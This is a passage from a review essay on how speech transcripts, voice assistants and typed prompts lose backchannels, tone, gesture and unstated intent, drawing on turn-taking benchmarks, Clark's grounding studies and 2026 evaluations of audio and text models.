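In one case, the doctor asks, "And your dad had lung cancer?" and the patient says "Mm-hm", but the transcript omits the reply. In another, someone answers "Mm-hm" to a question about good vision, and the transcript has "Is it" instead.

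The last row of the table overstates how much meaning was lost, at least for Google. Across the recordings, Google's recogniser wrote "mm-hm" as "um-hum" 733 times, and Tran and colleagues counted each one as an error. They judged that all 72 of Google's errors on clinical answers had lost the meaning, but many readers would take "um-hum" for a yes. Neither system turned a yes into a no, but Amazon's result is more worrying because its recogniser deleted 49 of the 76 sounds.

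The studio recordings were clearer than recordings from a real consulting room, so Tran and colleagues expect worse results in practice. On the other hand, students reading "mm-hm" from a page may not say it quite as patients do.

Seventy-six sounds in 36 visits is about two per visit, which is often enough to matter when one of them answers a question about an allergy. A recogniser's overall word error rate can't reveal the problem, because losing all 76 would raise it by only 0.06 percentage points.

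The error rates in both studies come from recognisers from 2023 or earlier, so they are not a reliable guide to products on sale in 2026. A buyer can easily repeat the tests by recording role-plays in which patients answer with "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", then counting how many of the answers reach the transcript. Tran and colleagues suggest that clinicians confirm such answers aloud. If a doctor says "so, no other operations", the recogniser has a better chance of catching the answer because it is now in words.

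### How full-duplex models differ

In a conventional voice assistant, a recogniser turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and then a synthesiser reads it out. The system also needs a way to decide when the user has finished speaking.

A full-duplex model listens while it speaks. Moshi, an open model from 2024, handles the user's speech and its own as parallel streams. Many times a second, it takes in the latest slice of the user's audio and produces the next slice of its own, which may be silence. Ben's "mm hm" can therefore influence the model without being transcribed first.

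Such models need training conversations in which each speaker has a separate track, because mixing the voices hides who was speaking when. These recordings are scarce. For *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) used software to separate the voices in public podcasts, which gave them about 415,000 hours of two-person talk in English and Japanese. In samples from the collection, Japanese speakers produced 5.6 backchannels a minute and English speakers 3.1. Both people talked at the same time for 21% of the conversation in Japanese and 10% in English. A model that has learned its timing from English may well seem inattentive in Japanese.

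### Backchannels mistaken for interruptions

A system that hears the sound can still respond to it badly. A "yeah" that means "go on" can sound the same at first as one that begins "yeah, but", so a system that reacts immediately has to guess which one it heard.

Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TURNBENCH*, measured the cost of guessing. They recorded 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors, and three annotators labelled each conversation. They then tested 14 systems for managing turns, most of them detectors that would work alongside a voice assistant. Four of them show the range of results on interruptions:

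| System | Interruptions detected | False alarms on backchannels and noises | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, using silence alone | 99.0% | 45.8% | 184 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | 10.7% | 9.3% | 159 ms |
| Kyutai SVAD | 89.8% | 8.1% | 559 ms |
| VAP, which predicts who will speak next | 94.5% | 10.7% | 994 ms |

The quick systems either stopped for nearly everything or missed most interruptions, and the accurate ones waited to hear more. Every system tested had more false alarms in casual talk than in arguments. With OpenAI's silence-based setting, the rate reached 54% in casual talk, where people use the most backchannels. An assistant on that setting would often stop speaking when the user was only showing that they were listening.

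A wait of half a second or a second may not be much of a drawback, because people also seem to wait to see whether an interruption is serious. When one of the actors interrupted another, the speaker kept going for a median of 1.48 seconds before giving up the turn, though the speaker may have recognised the interruption well before stopping.

Jiang and colleagues tested two full-duplex models, Moshi and Google's Gemini 3.1 Live, but only on the ends of turns, because they couldn't be sure that a model would be speaking when an interruption came. Their results therefore don't show how often such models mistake backchannels for interruptions. Gemini responded to 66% of the turn endings and wrongly started speaking at only 2% of the pauses within a turn. Its median delay was 1.2 seconds, including the time to generate a reply and send it over the network. In smooth changes of speaker, the human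 listeners started a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person had finished. If a person took 1.2 seconds to reply, the gap would suggest some trouble with the question.

### When to stay silent

A faster reply is not always better. A user who stops mid-thought wants time, and a user who asks "Why do I always do this?" may want no answer. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) built a test of these differences. They collected 9,728 moments, mostly from recorded conversations, and had annotators and a language model judge what the speaker wanted at each one, for example an immediate answer, a considered answer, a backchannel, or to be left to continue.

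To score timing, they compare two curves for each kind of moment. P(t) is the probability that the system has started speaking by time t, and H(t) is the same probability for people. Time zero is the end of the turn, so negative values of t are overlap. The gap between the curves is

∫ w(t) [P(t) − H(t)]² dt

where the weight w(t) is largest at the times when people usually respond. A system that always answers at once does well on direct questions and badly wherever people tend to wait or say nothing. The full score, which runs from 0 to 1, also takes in the length of replies and any disruptive overlap.

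The best of the eleven systems tested, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, while people scored 0.86. Most of the difference came from systems answering too readily. People replied within a second in 78% of cases where the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 7% of cases where the question was rhetorical. The speech model Moshi replied that quickly at least 95% of the time, even to rhetorical questions. On the part of the test about pauses, a dummy system that never spoke beat seven of the eleven models.

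The models were also too slow with backchannels. People started 63% of invited backchannels while the other person was still talking, compared with 14% for the best model, NVIDIA's PersonaPlex. Where a person's backchannel lasted about a second, the models typically produced a turn of more than eight seconds.

The annotators did not always agree on what a speaker wanted, which is partly a matter of opinion. Still, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with separate human judgements of the systems, compared with 0.46 for older pass-or-fail measures.

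### Continuing, adapting or stopping

Suppose a voice assistant is reading back Ana's booking, and when it says "Friday", she says "Saturday" over it. The assistant could stop and wait for her, or ignore her and keep reading. A person would probably say "Saturday, sorry" and finish the sentence.

In *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) looked for this third response, which they call adapting. They selected 300 moments from unscripted English conversations when a listener spoke over the speaker. They then replayed each conversation up to that moment and let PersonaPlex take over the speaker's part. In 208 cases, both the person and the model were speaking at the time and gave a response the researchers could classify.

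When the listener helped, for instance by supplying a word or correcting a detail, people adapted 68% of the time and PersonaPlex 35%. PersonaPlex carried on unchanged 42% of the time and stopped 23% of the time. In one case, the listener supplied a name the speaker was searching for. The person accepted the suggestion, while PersonaPlex continued with a different name.

PersonaPlex and people responded to backchannels very similarly, and each simply kept talking about 70% of the time. PersonaPlex stopped for 9% of backchannels and people for 5%, so this model was not especially prone to mistaking a backchannel for an interruption. People gave way to only 39% of real attempts to take the turn, and in 46% they answered or acknowledged the other person and kept talking. A benchmark that rewards an assistant only for stopping would count most of these human responses as failures.

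These results come from one fairly small model, and the comparison leaves out the many cases where it had already fallen silent. A language model classified the responses and agreed with a human reviewer on about three in four, with the least agreement on "adapted". The exact percentages could easily change. But the distinction is worth including in any test of a voice assistant, because a log that records only whether the assistant kept talking doesn't show whether it has switched to Saturday or is still booking Friday.

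## What tone, gaze and gesture add to the words

A developer can use a transcript's time stamps to put the pauses back, but the time stamps can't restore Ana's stress on "early" or her glance at her daughter, and a typed message never had either. How much this loss matters depends partly on what the medium lets people do instead.

### What each medium costs

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe a "principle of least collaborative effort", by which speaker and listener try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. So a speaker will often say something rough and let the listener help. In one of their examples, a speaker who is unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" with a rising tone and a short pause. The listener says "Yeah, Allegra", and the speaker continues with the right name. Without the rising tone, which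 made the name a question, "a man called Annegra" would look like something the speaker knew.

Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties, which they call constraints on grounding:

| | Face to face | Telephone | Text chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both are in the same surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Visibility: they can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility: they can hear each other | Yes | Yes | No |
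| Cotemporality: a message arrives roughly as its sender produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes, a whole message at a time |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Reviewability: the recipient can go back over a message | No | No | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can change a message privately first | No | No | Yes |

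The last column adapts their entry for "keyboard teleconferencing" to a current chat window, where people can edit a whole message before sending it.

When a medium lacks one of these properties, some ways of reaching an understanding take more effort. Clark and Brennan list eleven such "costs". Two fall on the speaker, who has to work out what to say and produce it, and two on the listener, who has to receive and understand it. They share the other seven: starting an exchange, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, showing things, making mistakes and repairing them.

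Face to face, a listener can easily time an "okay" to show exactly what it confirms. In typed chat, the timing is hard and the "okay" may interrupt. Pausing is easier in writing, though. In talk, people may read a silence as reluctance, so speakers start before they have found the best words, while a letter writer has time to find them.

Which method of confirming understanding takes the least effort also depends on the purpose. When British directory-enquiry operators gave out telephone numbers, callers repeated them back over 70% of the time, because a telephone number is useful only if every digit is correct.

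The framework predicts which methods people will give up when they change medium, but it doesn't quantify the drawbacks. Measuring those required an experiment.

### Building Lego with and without a view

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had pairs of Stanford students build Lego models. One student, the director, had a finished model that the other, the builder, couldn't see. The builder used loose blocks to copy it from the director's instructions. The ten models had six to eight blocks each and were designed so that the director couldn't describe them just by naming a familiar object, such as a bridge.

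For 14 pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. Another 14 pairs worked without it. On half the models, a second barrier stopped the partners from seeing each other's faces. In ten more pairs, the director recorded the instructions on tape for the builder to follow later.

| | Time per model | Words per model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director could see the blocks | 90 seconds | 213 | 4% |
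| Director could not see the blocks | 194 seconds | 450 | 5% |
| Taped instructions | 245 seconds to build, after 274 to record | Not reported | 39% |

Hiding the blocks more than doubled the time pairs took but hardly affected their accuracy, because they could talk until they were sure. The pairs who used tape couldn't do this, and the most accurate of them did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk. When Clark and Krych gave the worst tape to a second builder, he got nine of the ten models wrong, so most of the fault probably lay in the instructions.

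A long request to an assistant that starts work without replying is somewhat like those tapes. But the directors were speaking spontaneously, while someone who types a request can reread and rewrite it, so the 39% is a poor guide to how often typed requests fail.

### How gestures replace words

The video shows where the saved time came from. In one exchange, Doris tells Betty to take a short blue block. Betty picks one up, Doris looks at it and says where it goes, Betty puts it there, and Doris looks again before starting on the next block. Because Betty never speaks, a transcript would contain only Doris's instructions and wouldn't show that Doris checked each step by looking.

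In clips of eight pairs, Clark and Krych found 332 such actions by builders. In the most common type, at 40%, the builder held a block still just above the model, in effect asking "Does it go here?" In another 21%, the builder held up or set out a block for the director to inspect, in effect asking "This one?" Pointing or touching made up under 2%, presumably because the builders' hands were full of blocks.

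Directors answered these silent questions quickly, often in the middle of their own sentences. Jane was saying "and put it on the right hand half of the" when Ken held his block over the correct spot. She broke off to say "yes" about 0.3 seconds later, then finished her sentence.

An answer could also be a gesture. When one builder asked, "Oh, on top of the yellow and the blue?", the director shook their head, which an audio recording would miss.

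Seeing the blocks also changed the words people used. "This", "that", "here", "there" and similar expressions appeared in 31% of turns when the director could see the blocks and 11% when the director could not. In one clip, Tess tries a block in four places while Susan says "last two, not those two, not that two, but- yes those two", and they settle the position in about four seconds. A language model given only Susan's words could not work out where the block went, however well it understood English.

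Checking also took less time. On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, checks after the block was already in the right place took up 21% of the time when the director couldn't see the block, and 5% when the director could.

### When seeing the other person did not help

Seeing each other's faces made no reliable difference. Pairs were about eight seconds faster per model when they could see faces, but that could easily have been chance, and no other measure changed. Clark and Krych cite a 2003 review by Whittaker that found the same for most practical tasks. They also cite Kraut, Gergle and Fussell (2002), who found that people collaborating through computers worked more efficiently with a shared view of the task but gained nothing from seeing each other's faces.

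Designers of such a system have to decide, among other things, whether to transmit images of the people or of the objects, how often to refresh the images and how detailed to make them (Gergle, 2004, *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*). For an assistant that edits a document or changes a booking, the equivalent of the Lego table is the document or the calendar. On this evidence, access to those should be a much higher priority than a webcam.

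This evidence is limited, though, to practical tasks with a result that people could check, and the students had little reason to hide reluctance or embarrassment. A study of this size could also miss a small benefit. The students did use each other's faces when they could see them. When Jane didn't confirm a position, Ken looked up, and she waited until he was looking before shaking her head.

What someone looks at can matter more than their expression. Ben understood Ana's glance because he could see the child on the floor. A camera that showed only Ana's face would have recorded that she looked away, but not what she was looking at.

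### How much tone adds, in bits

A voice carries information even when the speaker can't be seen. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) point out in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that "I'm fine" can be reassuring, irritated, resigned, sarcastic or distressed. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of that information a transcript loses.

They used mutual information, which is the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be what a listener wants to know, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, and let X be the text or the audio. Then

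MI(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the sentences in a collection are sarcastic, H(Y) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. A channel would provide 1 bit if it always showed whether a sentence was sarcastic, and 0 bits if it gave no information about sarcasm.

Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, so Yadavalli and colleagues trained classifiers to predict Y from X and tested them on N new examples:

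H(Y | X) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 for every correct answer would leave 1 bit of uncertainty, which means the channel provided no information. A probability of 0.9 would leave only about 0.15 bits. A poor classifier leaves more uncertainty than a perfect one would, so this method tends to underestimate how much information a channel carries.

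The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and the audio classifiers were built on the speech models Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The sarcasm examples were 690 lines from television comedies. The emotion and question examples came from podcasts, and the emotions were divided into ten categories.

| | Audio | Text | Audio minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic or not | about 0.22 bits | about 0.02 bits | 0.20 bits |
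| Which emotion | about 0.5 bits | about 0.05 bits or less | 0.46 bits |
| Question or not | about 0.65 bits | about 0.27 bits | 0.38 bits |

Yadavalli and colleagues report the figures in the last column, and the approximate figures are calculated from their ratios. Audio carried more than ten times as much information as text about sarcasm and emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question. English often marks questions with word order, as in "Are you coming?", so the text already carries much of that information, though some questions, such as "You're leaving already?", have the word order of a statement.

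In bits, the loss was larger for questions than for sarcasm, although the ratio for questions was smaller. Text carried almost no information about sarcasm, so even the modest amount in the audio was ten times as much. The audio classifier still left nearly four-fifths of the uncertainty about sarcasm unresolved.

The main limitation is that each classifier received only one sentence. Sarcasm in "I really love this place!" is hard to detect without context, but may be easy to detect after three complaints about the food. Yadavalli and colleagues expect earlier text to add a lot of information about sarcasm and emotion, and earlier audio to add less. A stronger language model than GPT-2 might also extract more information from the same sentence.

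Some of the audio's advantage may not come from tone. The comedy recordings include studio laughter, which is a fairly good sign of a joke. For the question test, the researchers removed full stops, commas and question marks, which ordinary messages usually include.

How often the voice matters also varies with the material. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) looks at utterances where the cues to emotion conflict. In MELD, a collection of conversational speech, the voice conveyed the right emotion and the transcript was misleading in 23.9% of these utterances. In another collection, eNTERFACE, the figure was only about 3%.

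### Whether audio models use the tone they hear

A model that processes audio could recover some of this, but only if it uses the audio when the words suggest something else. In several tests from 2026, models often detected the tone but still based their answers on the words.

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, confused and whispered. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model, identified the style 82% to 85% of the time at the best layer. Three of the models could also describe the tone in words, but they were right only 20%, 23% and 54% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. One of them, Chroma, called "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

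The best of the three models, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised 94% of whispers and 85% of laughing speech. It was trained to produce speech as well as text, and Koduru and colleagues think this is why it relied more on the sound. But none of the models recognised more than 6% of confused speech, and confusion is one of the tones an assistant most needs to detect.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, gave models the same utterance as a transcript, as a transcript with a written note of the tone, and as audio. They tested 11 combinations of a model and a task, such as telling a question from a statement. In seven, the correct answer could be read from the model's internal state, but the model did worse with the audio than with the written note. Changing that state in the right direction shifted the model's answers towards the tone it had been ignoring, but also caused some wrong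 answers.

Both studies used fairly small open models. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 systems in September 2026, including nine commercial voice agents, on their actions rather than their descriptions of what they heard. Each of the 183 scenarios kept the caller's words the same but changed the sound, which changed the correct action. In one, a caller agrees to have their electricity disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The correct action is to put the disconnection on hold. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold.

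When the sound called for protecting the caller, the systems carried out the routine request anyway 41% of the time. A pipeline that read only a transcript did so 58% of the time, so hearing the call helped somewhat. Of the 23 systems that could also take text, 11 changed their actions in response to sound significantly more than the transcript pipeline did. The four leading systems nearly always responded to obvious alarm, such as panic or gasping. Even when they recognised a quieter state, such as confusion or resignation, they followed the words 52% of the time.

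Most of the speech was synthetic, and Mangla wrote the scenarios so that the right decision depended on sound, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary calls. The leading systems failed more from poor decisions than from poor hearing. On a scale from 0 to 1, perfect hearing would have raised their average score by only 0.04, and perfect decisions by 0.28. They did much better on emotional calls when their instructions stated the relevant rule, so a builder who wants an agent to pause when a caller sounds confused should probably include that in its instructions.

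*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), by Ayllon and colleagues at the voice-AI company Hume, also found that some voice agents relied largely on the transcript. Models judged an assistant's replies in conversations that differed in the emotion of the voice. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84% when it compared two options side by side and 55% when it judged them one at a time. GPT-4o scored 57% and 54%, respectively. A model may therefore appear sensitive to tone in one test but not in another.

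### When tone misleads a model

Sarcasm is a hard test because the tone of voice often contradicts the words. In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made two altered versions of English and Mandarin recordings. One kept the words but flattened the pitch and loudness, while the other kept the melody of the voice but made the words hard to understand. They measured how often the model Qwen3-Omni scored a randomly chosen sarcastic clip above a sincere one. After they adjusted for clip length, the model did better with the words than with the melody, by 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Mandarin on a scale from 0 to 1.

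The melody did raise the model's score for "sarcastic" on 75% of the Mandarin clips and 83% of the English ones, compared with a version that had neither clear words nor natural melody. But the scores rose almost as much for sincere clips, and the model still answered "No" every time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Hear What They Expect* that Qwen3-Omni missed less sarcasm but raised more false alarms when it was given the audio as well as the transcript of lines from English-language comedies. As a share of all clips, missed cases fell by 7.5 percentage points and false alarms rose by 9.8. They write in the abstract that audio didn't improve the detection of real sarcasm, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in missed cases. A fairer reading is that the audio made the model more likely to call any line sarcastic.

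The false alarms tended to have high pitch and irregular pauses. To test whether these were the cause, Chen and colleagues took sincere English clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses by about half. Two Qwen models then labelled between 34% and 61% of them sarcastic, even though sarcasm in the same collection tended to have a lower pitch than sincere speech. The same changes caused this error less often in Gemini 3 Flash, in 5% to 17% of cases across English and Mandarin.

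These clips came from comedy, where people perform their lines, so the rates may differ in ordinary talk. But a product that replaces a transcript with audio can swap one kind of mistake for another. For example, it may misclassify a customer's high, excited voice as joking.

### What writing can replace

People who write to each other have long had to make up for the missing voice. Yadavalli and colleagues mention commas, question marks, italics and emoji as ways to recover some of it, and cite a 2020 study by Holtgraves and Robinson which found that emoji can help readers recognise an indirect meaning. Ana could type "*early*, though". It would be better to type "early, because she's in bed by eight", since an assistant would learn more from that than Ben did from her tone and glance.

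Being able to revise and reread a message helps too. Clark and Brennan note that complicated instructions may be easier to read than to hear. Clark and Krych acknowledge that novelists and reporters make themselves understood without an immediate response from readers, apparently through training and practice.

Earlier messages can also make up for some of the loss. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni the text of the preceding conversation, it detected Mandarin sarcasm slightly better from flattened speech (0.756) than it had from the full voice without that context (0.734). In English, it still did worse from flattened speech with context (0.682) than from the full voice without it (0.775).

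A written description of how someone speaks can work better than the sound itself. In Mangla's test, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 40% of emotional calls when nobody had stated the rule. With the rule and a written description of the caller's delivery, that rose to 83%. A text-only model with just the description reached 76%, while no audio system without such help got above 57%. However, the descriptions were always right because they came from the scenario's specification, and software that has to describe a real caller will sometimes be wrong.

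All of these substitutes depend on somebody putting the tone into words or symbols. Clark and Krych distinguish signals, which people produce so that others will understand something, from symptoms, which others merely notice. Ana's stress on "early" was a signal, and she would probably find a way to type it. Her glance at her daughter may have been only a symptom. People often show hesitation, fear or confusion without meaning to, and they are unlikely to add words or emoji to convey it.

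Dictation can lose these signals too. Ana would think she had stressed "early" and wouldn't know that the transcript left out the stress. A builder can let her see and edit the transcript before the assistant acts, or have software add notes about her voice. Because models readily mistake a high pitch for sarcasm, a note such as "slower than usual, long pause before 'yes'" is safer than "reluctant", since it leaves the assistant free to ask what she meant.

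## How assistants infer what a request is for

Even with a perfect transcript or a carefully typed message, an assistant has to work out much of what the person wants. Suppose that on Monday 2 March, Ana types this to an assistant that can make bookings:

> book the italian again for next friday, just me and ben

She means Friday 13 March at half past eight, because her mother is coming to babysit that evening.

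### Where the missing details come from

The words themselves give the assistant an action, a rough date and the number of people. "Again" implies an earlier booking. "Next Friday" could be 6 March or 13 March, since some English speakers use it to mean the coming Friday and others the one after. Ana gives no time and doesn't name the restaurant.

Ana booked the family's dinner in the same chat, so the restaurant's name and booking page appear earlier in the conversation.

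The assistant may also have stored notes and files. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants usually add a fixed set of notes about the user to the model's input at the start of each conversation. One of the notes about Ana reads "eats early, daughter in bed by eight", so the assistant chooses six o'clock. Her calendar is empty on both Fridays, so it doesn't help the assistant choose the date.

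The assistant fills in the rest with defaults learned in training. The booking form accepts only one date, so the assistant picks 6 March as the more likely reading. It also picks an ordinary indoor table, a choice Ana would never think to question.

The model processes the message, the notes and the earlier conversation as one text, rather than in strictly separate stages. A stored note can therefore outweigh a hint in the message, as the bedtime note outweighed "just me and ben".

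The assistant replies that it has booked a table for two next Friday at 6 pm. Ana spots the wrong time and asks for 8:30, and the assistant changes it. She doesn't spot the wrong date, because the reply repeats her phrase "next Friday" and she reads it the way she meant it. Correcting the time also gives her more reason to think the other details are right. She would have noticed the mistake if the reply had given the date as "Friday 6 March".

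*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes these two problems. "Next Friday" is ambiguous because it can be read two ways, and the time is underspecified because Ana left it out. According to the paper, ambiguity is usually noticeable, but nothing in the text signals missing information, and an early assumption affects every later turn. For Ana it was the other way round. She had only one date in mind, so she didn't notice the ambiguity, and the assistant didn't mention the other reading.

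### Choices that assistants make without saying so

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, measured how often this happens when people ask for figures from a database. One request was for the "average rental price per day" of a group of films. An assistant can work out each film's daily price and average those, or it can divide the average price by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the first method gives $2.00 a day and the second gives $1.50. All four models they tested used the first method. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the second answer.

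Xu and colleagues built 204 tests of this kind. Each had one request that left a choice open and two otherwise identical requests that each specified one reading. The specific requests show whether a model that omits a reading can't compute it or just doesn't offer it. The instructions told the models to state any important assumption and to include queries for other readings.

| | Gave both readings, when it could compute both |
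|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

When asked only for a reading they had left out, the models computed it correctly 72% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. So most of these failures were failures to tell the user something the model could work out, which a more capable model won't necessarily fix.

The defaults are also hard to predict. In tests involving ties or counting, the models mostly followed the convention of two standard benchmarks. That convention also produces the simpler query, so the results don't show whether habit or simplicity explains the choice. On real questions from one of those benchmarks, BIRD, the models more often went against the convention, sometimes with good reason. One question is how many accounts in North Bohemia made transactions with a certain bank. BIRD's official answer is 2,260,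 which counts every matching row. Counting each account once gives 55, which is probably what most people would want, but a model that answers 55 gets no credit.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that asking a model the same thing several times and checking whether the answers differ often fails to detect an unclear request. They gave three models short programming tasks, one of which was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

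If a model would choose a different reading with probability ε, the chance that k independent attempts all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.1 and k = 29, this is just under 5%. After 29 identical answers, a tester can be fairly confident that the model would choose another reading less than a tenth of the time, but the answers may still all be wrong. On MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, a model consistently gave the same wrong solution in more than 10% of tasks. When the task descriptions were deliberately made vague or contradictory, the rate rose to over 50%. Some of these errors may have been ordinary programming mistakes, and a human programmer couldn't have guessed every hidden requirement either. But a human might have asked, whereas the models' code contained no sign that anything was missing.

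Xu and colleagues used one call to the model to decide whether a request could be read in more than one way, and separate calls to answer each reading. The share of ambiguous requests that had every reading answered was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than when the model gave a single answer.

### How people write to assistants now

People leave assistants more to infer than they used to. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations users had chosen to share publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the two researchers checked and corrected the labels. Among requests for a task, the share that left the action implicit rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. For example, a user might write "Here is my essay" or paste code without comment, instead of naming the action, as in "Translate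 the text below."

Part of this shift comes from longer conversations, where people can write "try again" or "the same for the rest". But opening messages also shifted by 12.2 points. Sentence fragments grew from 12.5% to 21.7% of indirect requests, and material pasted without any instruction grew from 11.3% to 18.3%. Polite questions such as "Can you translate this song?" fell from 24.8% to 12.4%.

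Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now trust ChatGPT to work out what they mean. This is plausible, but ChatGPT also gained many users between 2023 and 2025, so the change may come from new users rather than existing users changing their habits. In a small preliminary sample from a forum where enthusiasts discuss prompting, requests became more explicit instead.

The study also measured only whether a prompt names the action. A short prompt hasn't necessarily lost any intent. "To English", for example, is clear when it follows an earlier translation. "Translate this letter" names the action but doesn't specify whether the letter is for a judge or a grandmother.

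Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, drew a similar distinction when they compared messages that service chat users sent to human agents and to an AI assistant. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity differed by less than 1%, which could easily have been due to chance.

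Zhang and Yu then tried to make the blunt messages easier for a model trained on chats between people. They had another model rewrite the messages in a more polite and fluent style before the first model guessed what each customer wanted. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed useful cues. Training on a mixture of styles raised accuracy by 2.9%, though the mixture also contained about three times as many examples.

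### What missing detail costs

Researchers need two versions of the same request to measure how missing details affect the answers. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, started with 86,052 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, and kept 653. A typical question was "How do I remove this?", about a metal fitting left on a ceiling. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to include what the asker had left for the picture to show, and people checked the rewrites. The rewritten ceiling question mentions the fitting, the ceiling and the white hook that used to hang there. Both versions included the picture, and another model scored the answers against a checklist of up to five points.

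The team repeated the test with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites:

| | Korean, original | Korean, explicit | English, original | English, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

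Every model did better with the explicit questions. In Korean, the smallest model gained the most, so the larger ones were presumably already inferring some of the missing detail.

These gains are probably larger than they would be for everyday questions, because the researchers had removed questions that earlier models answered easily. Where the difficulty lay in recognising an object, the rewrites may also have given the assistant part of the answer by describing the object precisely.

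Choi and colleagues conclude that web search can't make up for what users leave out, because GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with search and 57.6% on the explicit ones without it. A fairer comparison allows search for both sets of questions. The gap between the two sets is 9.6 points without search and 4.1 with it for GPT-5, and 7.8 and 5.6 for GPT-5-Mini, so search recovered part of the loss, and more of it for the stronger model.

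Performance suffers much more when the missing detail can't be found in the picture or on the web. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tested incomplete questions in mathematics, medicine and programming on two older models, and performance fell by as much as 95.3%. Software that automatically improves prompts recovered little of this loss, as one would expect, since rewording a question doesn't add missing facts such as a patient's drug allergies.

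Checklists of what to mention for each kind of task helped much more. A coding checklist, for instance, reminds users to specify whether a list must keep its order. But a language model that could see the correct answer stood in for the users. Real users would probably gain less, because they might not realise that something they know, such as an allergy, matters to the request.

### Typing compared with speaking

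Speaking is quicker than typing for many people, so they might be expected to include more of what they want. Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026), in *Say What?*, let 919 students on a beginners' programming course choose between the two. The students saw examples of what a small program should do and described it to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the code. Those who spoke could edit the transcript before sending it. The table shows how often the first prompt produced working code:

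| | Count the negative numbers | Add up the even numbers | Find the last zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 52% | 58% | 36% |
| Spoken, then edited | 38% | 50% | 26% |
| Spoken, sent as transcribed | 35% | 38% | 31% |

On the first two problems, students who used unedited speech did significantly worse than those who typed, but students who edited their transcripts did not. Riegel and colleagues suggest that students who edit may do as well as those who type, though the figures hardly support this. Edited speech trailed typing by 8 to 14 points on every problem, and with only 26 to 35 students in that group each time, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The students also chose their own method, and 88.5% of them only ever typed, so those who spoke may have differed in other ways.

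Their comments help explain the preference. Many distrusted the transcription, and 15 mentioned their accents. Others said that typing let them think as they went and change earlier parts of a sentence, whereas they had to plan a spoken prompt in advance. But a few found that talking helped them get their ideas out.

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting hesitations and filler words helps five fairly small open models answer speech-like questions. They used a language model to turn written test questions into imitation speech, with fillers and false starts, then cleaned up the result in several ways. They also added typing errors to the written questions.

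| Version of the question | Change in accuracy, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Typing errors (average of six kinds) | −3.0% |
| Prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Casual speech | −7.4% |
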